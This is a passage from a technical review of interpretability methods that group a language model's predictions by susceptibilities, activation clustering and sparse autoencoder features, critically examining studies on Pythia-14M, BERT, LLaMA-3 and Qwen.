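Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on the same 3-million-weight model, in which earlier work had identified the induction circuit. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which included code, legal opinions and scientific papers. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to each layer's susceptibilities separately. PCA finds the directions along which the signatures vary most. Each component has a loading for every head, which describes how that head contributes to the variation.

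The first component accounted for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. All heads had similar loadings on it. Susceptibilities were broadly positive for word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, and negative for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that the model learned to divide text into words.

The method of estimating susceptibilities may contribute to this component. The formula includes the head's average φ<sub>C</sub> multiplied by the sample's average relative loss over a separate random walk in which all the weights move. That second average is the same for every head, so a prediction that is easily disrupted by weight changes anywhere in the network would tend to have more positive values for all the heads. Word endings and repeated sequences might be such predictions, since a model can often predict them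 with confidence. The very low correlation between susceptibility and ordinary loss counts somewhat against this explanation, but the researchers do not report a test that would rule it out.

The second component is more informative about individual heads, although it accounted for only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. All five heads in the induction circuit (two induction heads, two that attend to the previous token and one that attends to the current token) had positive loadings on it, and the other eleven heads had negative loadings. In the data, the component separated repeated sequences from word endings. Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit tends to express repeated sequences while the other heads suppress them.

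This is the best evidence from the small model that susceptibilities reflect a mechanism. PCA received no labels for the heads, and the same kind of split appeared in all four copies of the model, each trained from a different random seed. A chance match in every copy is very unlikely. But the researchers knew which circuit to look for. Someone without that knowledge would have had to decide that a component with less than 2% of the variance was worth interpreting.

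The third component was less clear. It was associated with closing brackets, and three of the five heads with positive loadings were already known to help match brackets. One of the other two seemed to specialise in verb-particle combinations and patterns such as the punctuation in web addresses. Baker and colleagues suggest that these could count as generalised brackets, but that stretches the meaning of "bracket" to fit what the head does.

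### Watching the groups form during training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model's susceptibilities through training. They plotted the 16-number signatures with UMAP, which places high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. They coloured each token by one of eight categories, such as word start, number or repeated sequence, which helped them see whether these categories had separated. They did not use an algorithm to divide the tokens into clusters.

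At step 900, the points formed a long, thin shape with little separation by category. The first principal component accounted for 98.81% of the variance, compared with 95.19% at the end of training. Repeated sequences still overlapped with other tokens at step 9,000 but were clearly distinct by step 17,500. Between those two checkpoints, the second component's share of the variance in repeated sequences rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The timing of this change agrees with independent measurements from earlier studies, which placed much of the induction circuit's development in the same period.

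The drawings also showed a group the researchers had not expected. By step 9,000, some spacing tokens, such as spaces and newlines, had separated from the rest. These tokens followed other spacing tokens, as in indented code. By the end of training, the group had rejoined the main body as a "spacing fin". Tokens farther out along the fin followed more spaces on average, and some on its edge followed hundreds.

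Wang, Baker and colleagues suggest that the model learned to count spaces. This would be a good example of finding a skill that nobody had listed in advance, but they have not identified a mechanism for counting. A model that became steadily more confident that a run of spaces will continue, without keeping a count, might show the same gradual change in susceptibility. Testing the model on text in which the correct next token depends on the exact number of spaces could separate these explanations.

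The overall arrangement was similar in all four copies of the model, even though different heads did the same jobs in different copies. The arrangement may still depend on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. This tokeniser often treats each space as a separate token, which makes spacing unusually prominent. UMAP can also distort distances, although the spacing tokens at step 9,000 still formed a separate group when the researchers raised the number of neighbours considered for each point from 45 to 125. Gordon and colleagues later clustered the susceptibilities themselves instead of inspecting plots, using the larger Pythia-14M.

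## The susceptibility clusters of Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues linked each sample to the samples with the most similar susceptibilities, then searched for groups with few links to the rest. They found 510 such groups. They released the work in January 2026 and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

### From susceptibilities to a graph

The 780,000 samples come in equal numbers from 13 sources, including web pages, code, court opinions, patents, emails from the energy company Enron, and DM Mathematics, a set of computer-generated math problems. DM Mathematics supplies one sample in 13, but more than 100 of the 510 cluster labels mention it. Repetitive text seems to form clusters more easily than ordinary prose, so the number of clusters on a subject is a poor measure of how much the model has learned about it.

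Each signature has 32 numbers, one for each of 32 components of the model, which measure how that component responds to extra weight on the sample. The paper describes the components as attention heads but does not list them. The random walks for each component recorded 400 settings of the weights. The computation ran on 16 H200 graphics processors for at most five days, or up to 1,920 processor-hours, for a model with only 14 million weights.

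Before comparing the signatures, the researchers rescaled each component's values to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that no component would dominate. They then subtracted each signature's own average, so (5, 4, 3) and (1, 0, −1) both become (1, 0, −1). Two samples are then close if the same components respond more than the others, even when one sample gets a stronger response overall.

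Gordon and colleagues make the second adjustment because most of the variation is common to all the components. The first principal component accounts for 71% of the variance, and they treat the subtraction as a way of removing it. In the 3-million-weight model, however, Baker and colleagues had interpreted the first component as evidence that the model divides text into words. The clusters therefore leave out a pattern that earlier work considered meaningful.

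The next step is to link each sample to its 45 nearest neighbours. A link between two samples has the weight

w = exp(−d² / (σ₁σ₂)),

where d is the distance between them and σ₁ and σ₂ are the distances from each to its own 45th neighbour. If both σ values are 2, samples at a distance of 1 get a weight of 0.78 and samples at a distance of 2 get 0.37. Scaling by σ means that "close" is relative to how crowded the neighbourhood is. The graph has at most about 35 million links, out of some 300 billion possible pairs. In QDG's graph, every sample had a link to thousands of unrelated ones, and this graph avoids that problem.

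### Conductance

The *conductance* of a group is the total weight of the links that leave it, divided by the total link weight of its members. If the members' total is more than half of the whole graph's, the divisor is instead the total link weight of the samples outside the group. A conductance near 0 means the group is well separated, and a conductance of 1 means all its links lead outside.

Suppose a graph has six samples. The token to predict is an asterisk in all of them, used for multiplication in A, B and C and for emphasis in D, E and F. The samples in each trio are all linked to one another, one link connects C and D, and every link has a weight of 1. A and B have two links each and C has three, so the multiplication trio has a total of 7. One link leaves the trio, so the trio's conductance is 1/7, or 0.14. A group made up of A and D has a conductance of 1, because the two are not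 linked to each other.

With 780,000 samples, there are too many possible groups to check them all, so Gordon and colleagues adapted a shortcut that Andersen, Chung and Lang published in 2009. It follows a random walk along the links from one sample, the seed. At each step, the walk has a fixed probability of jumping back to the seed. The share of time the walk spends on a sample is that sample's personalised PageRank, a variant of the score Google developed for ranking web pages.

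If the walk starts at A and jumps back with 20% probability, it spends about 35% of its time on A, 25% on C, 21% on B, 10% on D and 5% on each of E and F. The algorithm adds samples to the group in this order and calculates the conductance after each addition.

| Group so far | Weight of links leaving | Divisor | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| A, C | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
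| A, C, B, D | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A, C, B, D, E | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The conductance is lowest when the group contains A, B and C, so the algorithm returns the multiplication signs. On the real graph, the probability of jumping back is 0.1%, so the walk can travel much further. An approximation excludes samples that the walk rarely reaches, leaving roughly 10,000 candidates for each seed.

### What the search rejects

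Most samples lie in one large, dense region, which Gordon and colleagues call the main body. The candidates around a seed in this region form a rough ball, and the share of the ball's links that cross its surface shrinks as the ball grows. Conductance is therefore usually lowest when the group includes every candidate. This doesn't reveal a cluster, because the group's boundary is just the limit of the search.

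The algorithm deals with this by repeating the search from randomly chosen seeds. If the best group contains more than 99% of the candidates, it rejects the group as part of the main body and stops using any of those candidates as seeds. If the best group has fewer than 20 members, it rejects the seed as an isolated point. It accepts any other group as a cluster and removes its members from the list of seeds. As the main body drops out of the list, more of the seeds fall near its edges, where most of the clusters are. The search ends when fewer than 0.1% of the samples are left.

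This procedure can miss very common skills, because the search may never reach the boundary of a pattern that covers far more than 10,000 samples. For instance, the researchers' UMAP plot shows a region of full stops that end ordinary sentences, but the researchers list no cluster for it. They did find a cluster of full stops that end mathematical statements.

The 510 clusters have a mean size of 976, or about 498,000 memberships in total, so at least about 36% of the 780,000 samples belong to no cluster. The unclustered share could be higher, because the published algorithm removes samples only from the list of seeds, and a later cluster could include members of an earlier one. Gordon and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a hard clustering, with each sample in exactly one cluster.

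Similarly, the paper describes the search as rejecting groups whose conductance exceeds a threshold, but the published algorithm and settings include no such threshold. As written, the algorithm would accept a poorly separated group if it had at least 20 members and left out at least 1% of the candidates.

### One token in several clusters

If susceptibilities reflect how the model makes a prediction, the same token should fall into different clusters when it has different roles. Asterisks appear in two clusters as multiplication signs and in a third as markers of emphasis. Opening brackets before a function's argument are clustered separately from those before an option in a multiple-choice question, and dollar signs that begin a LaTeX formula are clustered separately from those that end one. The token "00" is in one cluster when it gives the minutes in a time and in another when it is part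 of a hexadecimal number.

The preceding few tokens would often be enough to make these distinctions, as with the slashes and the word "to" in the smaller model. For instance, a multiplication sign usually follows a number or a variable.

Line breaks are more informative, because they help answer the earlier question of whether line length or just the shared token produced QDG's cluster 100. Gordon and colleagues found a similar cluster of line breaks in wrapped legal text. They also found separate clusters for line breaks after sentences, HTML tags and answers to mathematics problems, so the shared token cannot be the whole explanation. But the wrapped lines come mainly from court opinions, so the cluster may depend on the kind of document as much as on line length.

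### Different tokens in one cluster

Conversely, some clusters contain different tokens with the same role. One contains the variables h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign. Others contain "thus", "therefore" and "hence", or the names of months and seasons. A cluster of closing quotation marks includes both the marks alone and tokens that combine a mark with a comma or full stop.

Gordon and colleagues conclude from the variables that the model treats the letters as computationally equivalent after a multiplication sign. Their full list of clusters suggests that this is only partly true, because s and t after a multiplication sign share another cluster, and z has its own. If the clusters reflected only a variable's role, these letters should all be together. Exponents are also split, with 4 to 7 in one cluster while others contain only 2 or only 3. The clusters seem to depend on both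 the role and the token.

### Linked clusters

Some clusters correspond to successive parts of a longer structure, such as an HTML tag. There are clusters for the opening angle bracket, tag names such as "div" and "span", attributes such as "class", and the bracket that completes the tag. Others cover the start of the closing tag, its name and its final bracket. To predict the name in a closing tag, a model has to use earlier text to determine which tag is still open.

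Gordon and colleagues call this a network. They imagine a link from one cluster to another when members of the first often appear in the context of samples in the second. They describe similar networks for blocks of code, LaTeX formulas and mathematics problems. In the mathematics problems, "Let" or "Suppose" comes first, then a variable, then an instruction such as "Calculate".

The researchers assembled these networks by reading the clusters, and they do not report how often the links occur. The parts of HTML always come in roughly this order, so such a network would appear even if the model handled each part separately. A better test of whether the model connects the parts would be to change the opening tag and check which components pass the change on to the closing tag.

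### Reading the members

Labels can make a cluster seem more uniform than it is, so Gordon and colleagues also took 30 random members from each of twelve clusters and judged whether they fitted the cluster's theme. They had chosen some of the clusters at random, some because their tokens were unusually varied, and others as good examples of patterns based on meaning or grammar. In seven of the twelve, including all those chosen at random, more than 90% of the sampled members fitted.

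The main text describes the test as an evaluation of 30 randomly selected clusters, but the appendix shows 30 samples from each of twelve clusters, only some of which were chosen at random. There is therefore less evidence for the other 498 clusters than the main text suggests.

The scores also leave out samples that the researchers marked as uncertain. Counting those as failures reduces the number of clusters above 90% from seven to four. One of these four is labelled as the content of HTML closing tags, but the researchers tested it against a broader theme, closing tags or citations. At least four of the 28 samples counted as fitting were citation keys beginning with "b", which is also the name of an HTML tag. Counting those four samples as failures would lower the cluster's score from 93% to 80%.

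The seven clusters that scored above 90% are small, with between 60 and 330 members, well below the mean of 976. The three largest of the twelve, with 1,737 to 7,071 members, scored between 56% and 77%. A cluster of capital letters in names and abbreviations scored lowest. Weighting the twelve scores by cluster size gives about 72%. The small clusters are probably very consistent, but a clustered sample is more likely to be in a large one.

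Some of the members that did not fit a cluster's theme were still related to it. In the months and seasons cluster, for example, they included years and the word "date". Such errors are more consistent with an imprecise boundary than with a random group.

### Matches with sparse autoencoder features

Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned features. No autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used ones that Lan and colleagues had trained on the larger Pythia-70M. They searched 98,304 features, 32,768 in each of three layers.

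For up to 30 members of each cluster, they ran the larger model on a window of 60 tokens around the target token. A feature counted as active on a member if its activation at the target token was at least 0.1 and in roughly the top tenth of the window. It matched the cluster if it was active on at least 80% of the members tested. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching feature.

The researchers measured how often each matched feature was active on members of 20 other clusters, and nearly all the rates were below 5%. For example, a feature that matched the cluster of "True" and "False" answers was active on 90% of that cluster's members and 0.2% of the members of the other clusters. With so many features to choose from, some matches could be accidental, but the low rates make it unlikely that most are.

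It is less clear what a match means, because a susceptibility concerns the prediction of a token from the text before it, while the feature's activation comes from the token's own position, after the model has read it. A feature that only detects the word "and" would match any cluster in which every sample ends in "and". Four separate clusters of "and" all match the same feature. That feature may represent only the word, in which case it can't confirm the finer distinctions between the clusters.

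Features with no obvious connection to a cluster's theme can also meet the standard. One feature matches five clusters: "Let" at the start of mathematics problems, the variable v after "Let", a LaTeX command, part of a function name in computer code, and part of an Enron email address. A cluster without a match may still be meaningful, because several features usually represent a token together and possibly none of them reaches 80%. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate.

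The comparison therefore supports only the claim that, for about half of the clusters, another method applied to another model detects something their target tokens have in common. To show that more than token identity is involved, the researchers could have run the same test on random groups of samples that share a target token.

### Replacing the random walk with plain noise

If the shape of the loss around the trained weights is informative, the clusters should get worse when the loss has no effect on the random walk. Gordon and colleagues tested this by setting nβ, which controls how strongly the loss steers the walk away from high losses, to zero. The walk then adds Gaussian noise of equal size to all the weights. In the main experiment nβ was 3, a tenth of the value Baker and colleagues had used, so the loss influenced the walk, but not strongly.

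| | Main experiment | Plain noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Mean cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Samples in a cluster, at most | 64% | 21% |
| Average token entropy (higher means more varied tokens) | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variance from the first principal component | 71% | 87% |

With plain noise, opening and closing quotation marks also stopped forming separate clusters. The start of a closing HTML tag still had a cluster, but the opening angle bracket no longer did.

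The noise version may do worse because all the components respond in much the same way, as the higher share for the first principal component shows. With perfect sampling, the loss term in the main experiment reduces the variance of the walk elevenfold along a direction with a curvature of 1,000, but by only 1% along one with a curvature of 1. Without that term, the steepest directions could dominate the covariances and hide smaller differences between components. The preconditioning in Gradient Atoms addressed a similar problem.

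The shape of the loss therefore seems to help, although plain noise still produced more than half as many clusters. Both versions use covariances calculated from the trained model's losses, so the comparison does not measure how many clusters would appear with an untrained model or with text alone. Gordon and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no clear measure of cluster quality. More and larger clusters are not necessarily better, so the lost distinction between opening and closing quotation marks is more persuasive than the totals.

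## Clustering activations

The susceptibilities of Pythia-14M took up to 1,920 processor-hours to compute. Activations take far less computation, because the model only has to process the text once. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz et al., 2025) used different text and collected them in about 25 GPU-hours from LLaMA-3-8B, which has more than 500 times as many weights as Pythia-14M.

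Clustering activations is much older than the other methods. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words, then clustered its activations. Nouns and verbs fell into separate groups, and the nouns divided further into animate and inanimate, though Elman had given the network no such labels.

### What an activation records

A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. Researchers usually use the vector after one chosen layer as the signature. It reflects the token at that position, the context and, especially in later layers, the model's prediction of the next token.

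Clustering activations groups samples by context alone, while the other methods also take the next token into account. Suppose two samples contain the same text up to a full stop, then one continues with a new sentence and the other with a line break. The activation at the full stop is the same in both, because it depends only on the text so far. The gradients and susceptibilities differ because they also depend on the actual next token.

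Two samples usually have similar gradients only if their activations and error signals are both similar. Activation clustering doesn't use the error signals. If the model represents two contexts similarly but would have to correct its predictions in unrelated ways, the samples' activations will be close but their gradients will be far apart.

An activation can also contain information that the prediction doesn't need. After "John gave a drink to", the vector may record that the scene is a store, which doesn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John". Two texts set in stores could be clustered together even if the model uses different mechanisms to continue them.

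### Layer, position and distance

The choice of layer matters because the vector changes from layer to layer. In LLaMA-3, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues found that tokens of one type, such as commas or adjectives, have similar activations in early layers and more distinct ones in later layers. Clustering might therefore put commas in one group at an early layer and in several groups at a late layer.

A cluster's meaning depends on the token positions where its activations are taken. In the "Mary" sentence, the activation at "John" mostly describes John, while the model predicts "Mary" from the activation at the final "to". Most studies label a cluster by the tokens at those positions, so the label describes what the model has just processed, whereas QDG's labels describe what comes next. Researchers who want one activation to represent a whole text can use the activation at a summary token. *Latent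 Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) clusters summary-token activations together with those of ordinary words, so a cluster may contain words, whole sentences or both.

As with gradients, the choice of distance measure can change which samples are neighbours, because straight-line distance depends on the lengths of the vectors and cosine similarity does not. Scaling every vector to length 1 makes both measures give the same neighbours, because the squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

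Subtracting the average activation can matter even more, because a component common to all the activations can hide the differences between them. For example, the vectors (8, 1) and (8, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.97, but if the average is (8, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

### A thousand clusters in BERT

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) is the early large study. BERT has 12 layers and learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so its activations for a word reflect what comes after it as well as before. The researchers took 250,000 sentences of news and kept about 210,000 tokens, after dropping function words such as "the" and "of" and any word that occurred only once or more than ten times. This kept the data small enough to cluster, but it also removed many of the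 words that carry grammar.

They used Ward's method, a form of agglomerative clustering. It starts with every token in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres. If two clusters have n and m members and their centres are a distance d apart, merging them adds nm/(n + m) × d². Merging two single tokens at a distance of 2 adds 2, while merging two clusters of ten at a distance of 1 adds 5, so the method merges the single tokens first even though they are farther apart. The method needs the distances between all pairs of points, which take about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 tokens.

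Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer after two standard ways of choosing the number gave unreliable results. Three annotators then read 279 randomly chosen clusters from the final layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful. Their agreement was 0.61 by Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators also looked at 187 pairs of clusters that the algorithm would have merged next, and judged that 142 pairs made sense as a single group.

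A cluster counts as "meaningful" if its words share any linguistic relation, including a common ending, so the standard is easy to meet. Some clusters are still surprisingly specific. One contains decimal numbers used as percentages, and its nearest neighbour in the tree contains decimal numbers used for amounts of money. Others separate land, sea and flying animals. Another groups "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper" and "Maid". It also includes "housekeeping" from a sentence praising welfare staff for uncovering a benefits error. That cluster could reveal a bias, but it doesn't show that the association affects what BERT predicts.

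A cluster counted as matching an established category if at least 90% of its tokens had the same label. The table gives the results for all 1,000 clusters in the final layer, along with the layers where each kind of match was most common. The embedding layer is the starting point, before the network has added any context.

| Category | Matching clusters in the final layer | Layers with the most matches |
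|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 30% | Middle and higher |
| Capitalisation | 23% | Higher |
| Semantic tag, such as a place or a person | 10% | Middle and higher |
| Detailed grammatical category (CCG) | 8.7% | Middle and higher |
| Place within a phrase | 6.3% | Middle and higher |
| Meaning group in WordNet, a lexical database | 3.9% | Embedding and lower |
| First word of a sentence | 3.5% | Last |
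| Shared sequence of letters | 2.0% | Embedding |
| Psychological word list (LIWC) | 1.5% | Embedding and lower |
| Suffix | 0.5% | Lower-middle |

Spelling therefore matters most near the input, and grammar matters most after the network has incorporated context. The percentages overlap because some clusters, such as one of surnames, match both a part of speech and capitalisation. Many clusters fail to match because they span several narrow categories. Merging the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones raised the match rate from 30% to 50%.

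The labels are not fully independent of the model, because Dalvi and colleagues used classifiers built on BERT to label the words with parts of speech and the other grammatical and semantic tags. The classifiers may have mislabelled some words for the same reasons that those words' activations in BERT clustered together.

### Other models and faster algorithms

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the comparison automatically on seven models. Averaged over layers, the share of clusters that matched at least one category ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-R, and was 47.2% for the version of BERT that Dalvi and colleagues had used. The results were similar with other samples of the news text and other numbers of clusters.

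XLM-R's high match rate may come largely from its tokeniser, with little contribution from grammar or meaning. XLM-R is a multilingual model whose tokeniser cuts words into many short pieces. The clusters of both multilingual models in the study consisted largely of tokens with the same letters, and in one case 48% of a model's clusters matched a shared letter sequence. A low match rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is worse, since XLNet outperforms BERT on a standard set of language tasks.

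Many of the unmatched clusters combined several properties. One contained country names and the related adjectives, and another contained different forms of verbs with similar meanings. Sajjad and colleagues could describe most of the unmatched clusters by combining three existing categories. This makes the clusters easier to explain, but there are so many possible combinations that some would fit by chance.

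The memory that Ward's method needs has led researchers to look for replacements. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared it with k-means, using 600 clusters per layer. They measured both alignment, the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words belong to one category, and coverage, the share of categories that have at least one such cluster. These are the results for parts of speech in BERT:

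| Algorithm | Tokens | Layer | Alignment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward's method | 245,000 | 12 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| K-means | 245,000 | 12 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| K-means | 906,000 | 10 | 58.8% | 64.4% |
| K-means | 906,000 | 11 | 64.8% | 68.9% |
| K-means | 906,000 | 12 | 68.3% | 75.5% |

For the same layer and categories, alignment varied by 20 points depending on the algorithm and the amount of data. The rise in alignment towards layer 12 is weak evidence about ordinary language models, because the researchers had first fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, and the last layers of such a model tend to separate the labels it has to produce. They fine-tuned it so that they would have categories a good algorithm should recover.

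Fine-tuning may also explain why k-means did so well. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) notes that k-means, unlike agglomerative clustering, assumes that clusters are nearly spherical and similar in size. Dalvi and colleagues had found that BERT's clusters were irregular. Assigning new tokens to the cluster with the nearest centre gave inaccurate results, so they trained a classifier instead. But they used a BERT that had not been fine-tuned. If fine-tuning draws the words of each class together, it would produce the compact groups that suit k-means.

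A newer alternative learns a "codebook", a fixed list of vectors, and replaces each activation with the nearest one. A small network first adjusts the activations, and a second one reconstructs the originals from the chosen vectors, so the codebook must preserve useful information. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) processed 500,000 tokens in about 9 minutes with 2.5 gigabytes of memory. K-means took 7 minutes and 17.5 gigabytes, while hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for only 100,000 tokens. The codebook makes larger studies practical, but it still assigns every activation to exactly one entry.

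### Splitting Qwen's activations into 2,048 clusters

A recent experiment used k-means to cluster activations from a larger chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The activations were taken after layer 20 for nearly 25 million tokens from the Pile. The experimenter subtracted the average from each vector, scaled it to length 1, and ran k-means on a random million of these vectors to find 64 clusters. The experimenter then split every cluster in two, five times in a row, which gave a tree with 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048 clusters at the lowest level.

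The published examples from the first level include clusters of adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The nouns split into physical and abstract things, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. The verbs split less neatly, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" appearing on both sides. This is a risk with any such tree, because k-means always returns two groups. At the lowest level, the word "in" has several clusters, including ones for its use after verbs, in medical texts and at the start of a sentence.

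To score the clusters, the experimenter showed Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of 20 snippets, with one token highlighted in each snippet. One set came from a single cluster, and the other contained one snippet from each of 20 different clusters. Gemini identified the single-cluster set about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It succeeded about 79% of the time when the test used features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer.

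Two aspects of the test inflate the 97%. The test used the 20 snippets closest to the cluster's centre, so the score does not measure how well a typical member fits. The judge could succeed just by noticing that the same word was highlighted every time. Using the closest snippets also makes the comparison with the autoencoder unfair. At the first level, each cluster had about 161,000 snippets, so the 20 tested were roughly the top 0.01%. Each autoencoder feature had only about 39, so its 20 included many on which it was barely active. The experimenter acknowledges that this could explain the gap.

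The experiment also replaced single activations with the centre of a cluster. In one published case, the prompt was "import java", the start of a line of code, and the replacement came from a cluster that mostly contains the token "org" in similar lines. The model then wrote package names that follow "org". In the other, the centre of a cluster of full stops made the model begin a new sentence in the middle of an old one. Both results suggest that a centre largely encodes which token the model has just processed. This information helps predict the next token, but many different skills may use it.

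### Activation states that recur

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues start from a different idea. They propose that a network's activity mirrors the regularities in its training data, so that it can be divided into recurring states, or "chunks", much as people divide a stream of speech into words. For each layer of LLaMA-3-8B, they learned a dictionary of 2,000 vectors from the activations on Jane Austen's novel *Emma*. Training adjusts the dictionary to raise the average of

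max<sub>k</sub> cos(D<sub>k</sub>, x),

where x is an activation and D<sub>k</sub> is the k-th entry. Only the best match counts, so this is close to k-means with cosine similarity. A text then becomes a sequence of entries in each layer, and the researchers can follow which states come and go as the model reads.

Some entries corresponded closely to a part of speech, such as possessive nouns. These correlations peaked in the earlier layers and continued into later ones. In BERT, matches with parts of speech were most common in the middle and higher layers. The two models differ in many ways, and the studies also use different measures. The chunk study reports the single best entry for each part of speech, while the BERT study counts all matching clusters.

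In the tenth layer, the cosine between an activation and its best entry was typically around 0.5, so the entry accounted for only about a quarter of the activation's squared length. The rest could be noise or other properties of the token that a single entry can't represent.

The mirror hypothesis also allows for recurring states that have nothing to do with skill, since even an untrained network responds the same way to identical inputs. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks, but only small recurrent networks on artificial sequences. In these sequences, "CD" continued differently in "ABCD" than in "CDAB". The trained network went through more varied states than the untrained one, which is consistent with it having learned to tell the two contexts apart.

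### Several units for one token

Suppose an English novel contains the sentence 'She read aloud, "Il a deux livres."' The word "livres" is French, plural and part of a quotation. In the table, the three numbers in each activation stand for these three properties. The three clusters have centres at (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3).

| Token | Activation | Nearest cluster | Properties present |
|---|---|---|---|
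| "livre" in a French text | (3, 0, 0) | French | French |
| "books" in narration | (0, 3, 0) | Plural | Plural |
| "house" in dialogue | (0, 0, 3) | Quotation | Quotation |
| "livres" in the quoted line | (3, 2, 2) | French | French, plural, quotation |

"Livres" is 2.8 from the French centre and 3.7 from each of the other centres, so k-means puts it with the French words. The cluster assignment doesn't show that "livres" has anything in common with "books". If another layer represented the same token as (2, 3, 2), k-means would put it with the plurals instead, even though all three properties would still be present.

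Adding more clusters would not solve this. A cluster for quoted French plurals would describe "livres" accurately, but it would still be separate from the cluster for English plurals in narration. Covering every combination of three yes-or-no properties takes 8 clusters, and with 20 properties it takes more than a million. The BERT clusters that needed several labels are probably such combinations.

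A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents each property separately. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. For an activation x, it computes a strength for each feature,

f<sub>j</sub> = max(0, w<sub>j</sub> · x + b<sub>j</sub>),

and then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of the features' directions, x̂ = c + Σ<sub>j</sub> f<sub>j</sub>d<sub>j</sub>. In its standard form, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + β Σ<sub>j</sub> f<sub>j</sub> over many activations, with the directions held to a fixed length. As in Gradient Atoms, the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. Given one feature per property, the SAE would represent "livres" with all three features active, and 20 properties would need only 20 features.

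The example is easier than real data because each property has its own axis. An SAE usually has many more features than the activation has numbers (the one in the Qwen experiment has 65,536), so the features' directions have to overlap. Training also does not guarantee a feature for "plural". It may produce several narrower ones, and the result can depend on the random seed and the number of features.

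Comparisons between SAEs and clusters often ignore an SAE's ability to use several features at once. Yu and colleagues compared their codebook with SAE features on Qwen3.5-2B by removing a concept's direction from the activation the model uses to classify a text, then measuring how much the model's confidence changed. The change was larger for the codebook on all three tasks: 0.444 against 0.338 for news topics, 0.296 against 0.058 for film reviews, and 0.304 against 0.093 for toxic comments. But they kept only the strongest SAE feature for each token, and represented each feature by the average activation of the tokens where it was strongest. This turns the SAE into a hard clustering with many small groups. The test shows that the roughly 400 codebook entries are more useful than single SAE features for explaining a classification, but it doesn't measure how well several features would do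 together.

An SAE by itself doesn't group samples by skill either. "French" and "plural" are properties the model represents, and a skill such as making a French adjective agree with its noun would use both. One way to look for skills is to list each sample's active features and cluster the lists. A natural measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. A quoted French plural would share two of three features with an unquoted one, for an index of 0.67, but only "plural" with the word "books", for an index of 0.33.

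*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses this index to hierarchically cluster sparse interventions on Gemma-2-2B, each associated with a concept such as loans and mortgages or electrical charge. This groups concepts whose interventions overlap and leaves concepts that fit no group unassigned. Hard clustering of samples would bring back the original problem, because "livres" would again have to join either the French words or the plurals. Keeping the lists of features avoids that choice, but researchers then have to work out which combinations of features the model uses together.

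## Why many clusters follow the surface of the text

Activation clusters often collect tokens of one kind, such as commas, surnames or uses of the word "in". Among clusters of predictions, most QDG clusters consist of samples with the same next token, and many susceptibility clusters cover a single punctuation mark or part of a fixed phrase. Many of these clusters may reflect only the surface of the text, meaning the predicted token and the few tokens around it, and reveal little about how the model works. But surface clusters can arise in several ways, and in some of them the cluster describes the model accurately.

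### What the clusters contain

Gordon and colleagues sort their 510 clusters from Pythia-14M into grammar, mathematics, code, formatting, bigrams and other. Few of the clusters concern what a text is about. A rough count of their list gives 135 clusters for grammar, 110 for mathematics, 100 for formatting, 60 for code and 36 for bigrams. The boundaries between these categories are loose. For example, one cluster for "the" in "to the" is listed under bigrams and another under code.

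Within each bigram cluster, the next token and the words just before it are nearly always the same, as with "States" after "United" or "on" after "based". Gordon and colleagues expected such clusters because a pair of tokens that only occur together is the simplest kind of mode. They suggest that the model processes these phrases as single units. That may be true, but near-identical texts would have similar signatures under almost any method, and a search for common word pairs would find the same groups.

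Token entropy measures how varied the next tokens in a cluster are. If a share q<sub>v</sub> of the members have v as their next token, the entropy is −Σ q<sub>v</sub> ln q<sub>v</sub>. It is 0 when all the members have the same next token, 0.33 when 90% have one token and the rest have another, and 0.69 when the members are split evenly between two tokens. The mean for the susceptibility clusters is 1.23. Gordon and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm, but this mean corresponds to about 3.4 equally common tokens if they used natural logarithms and 2.3 if they used base 2, out of a vocabulary of 50,304. It could also come from many clusters with one next token and a few with dozens. Of the eleven clusters or groups of clusters that the researchers highlight on their UMAP plot, six have a single next token.

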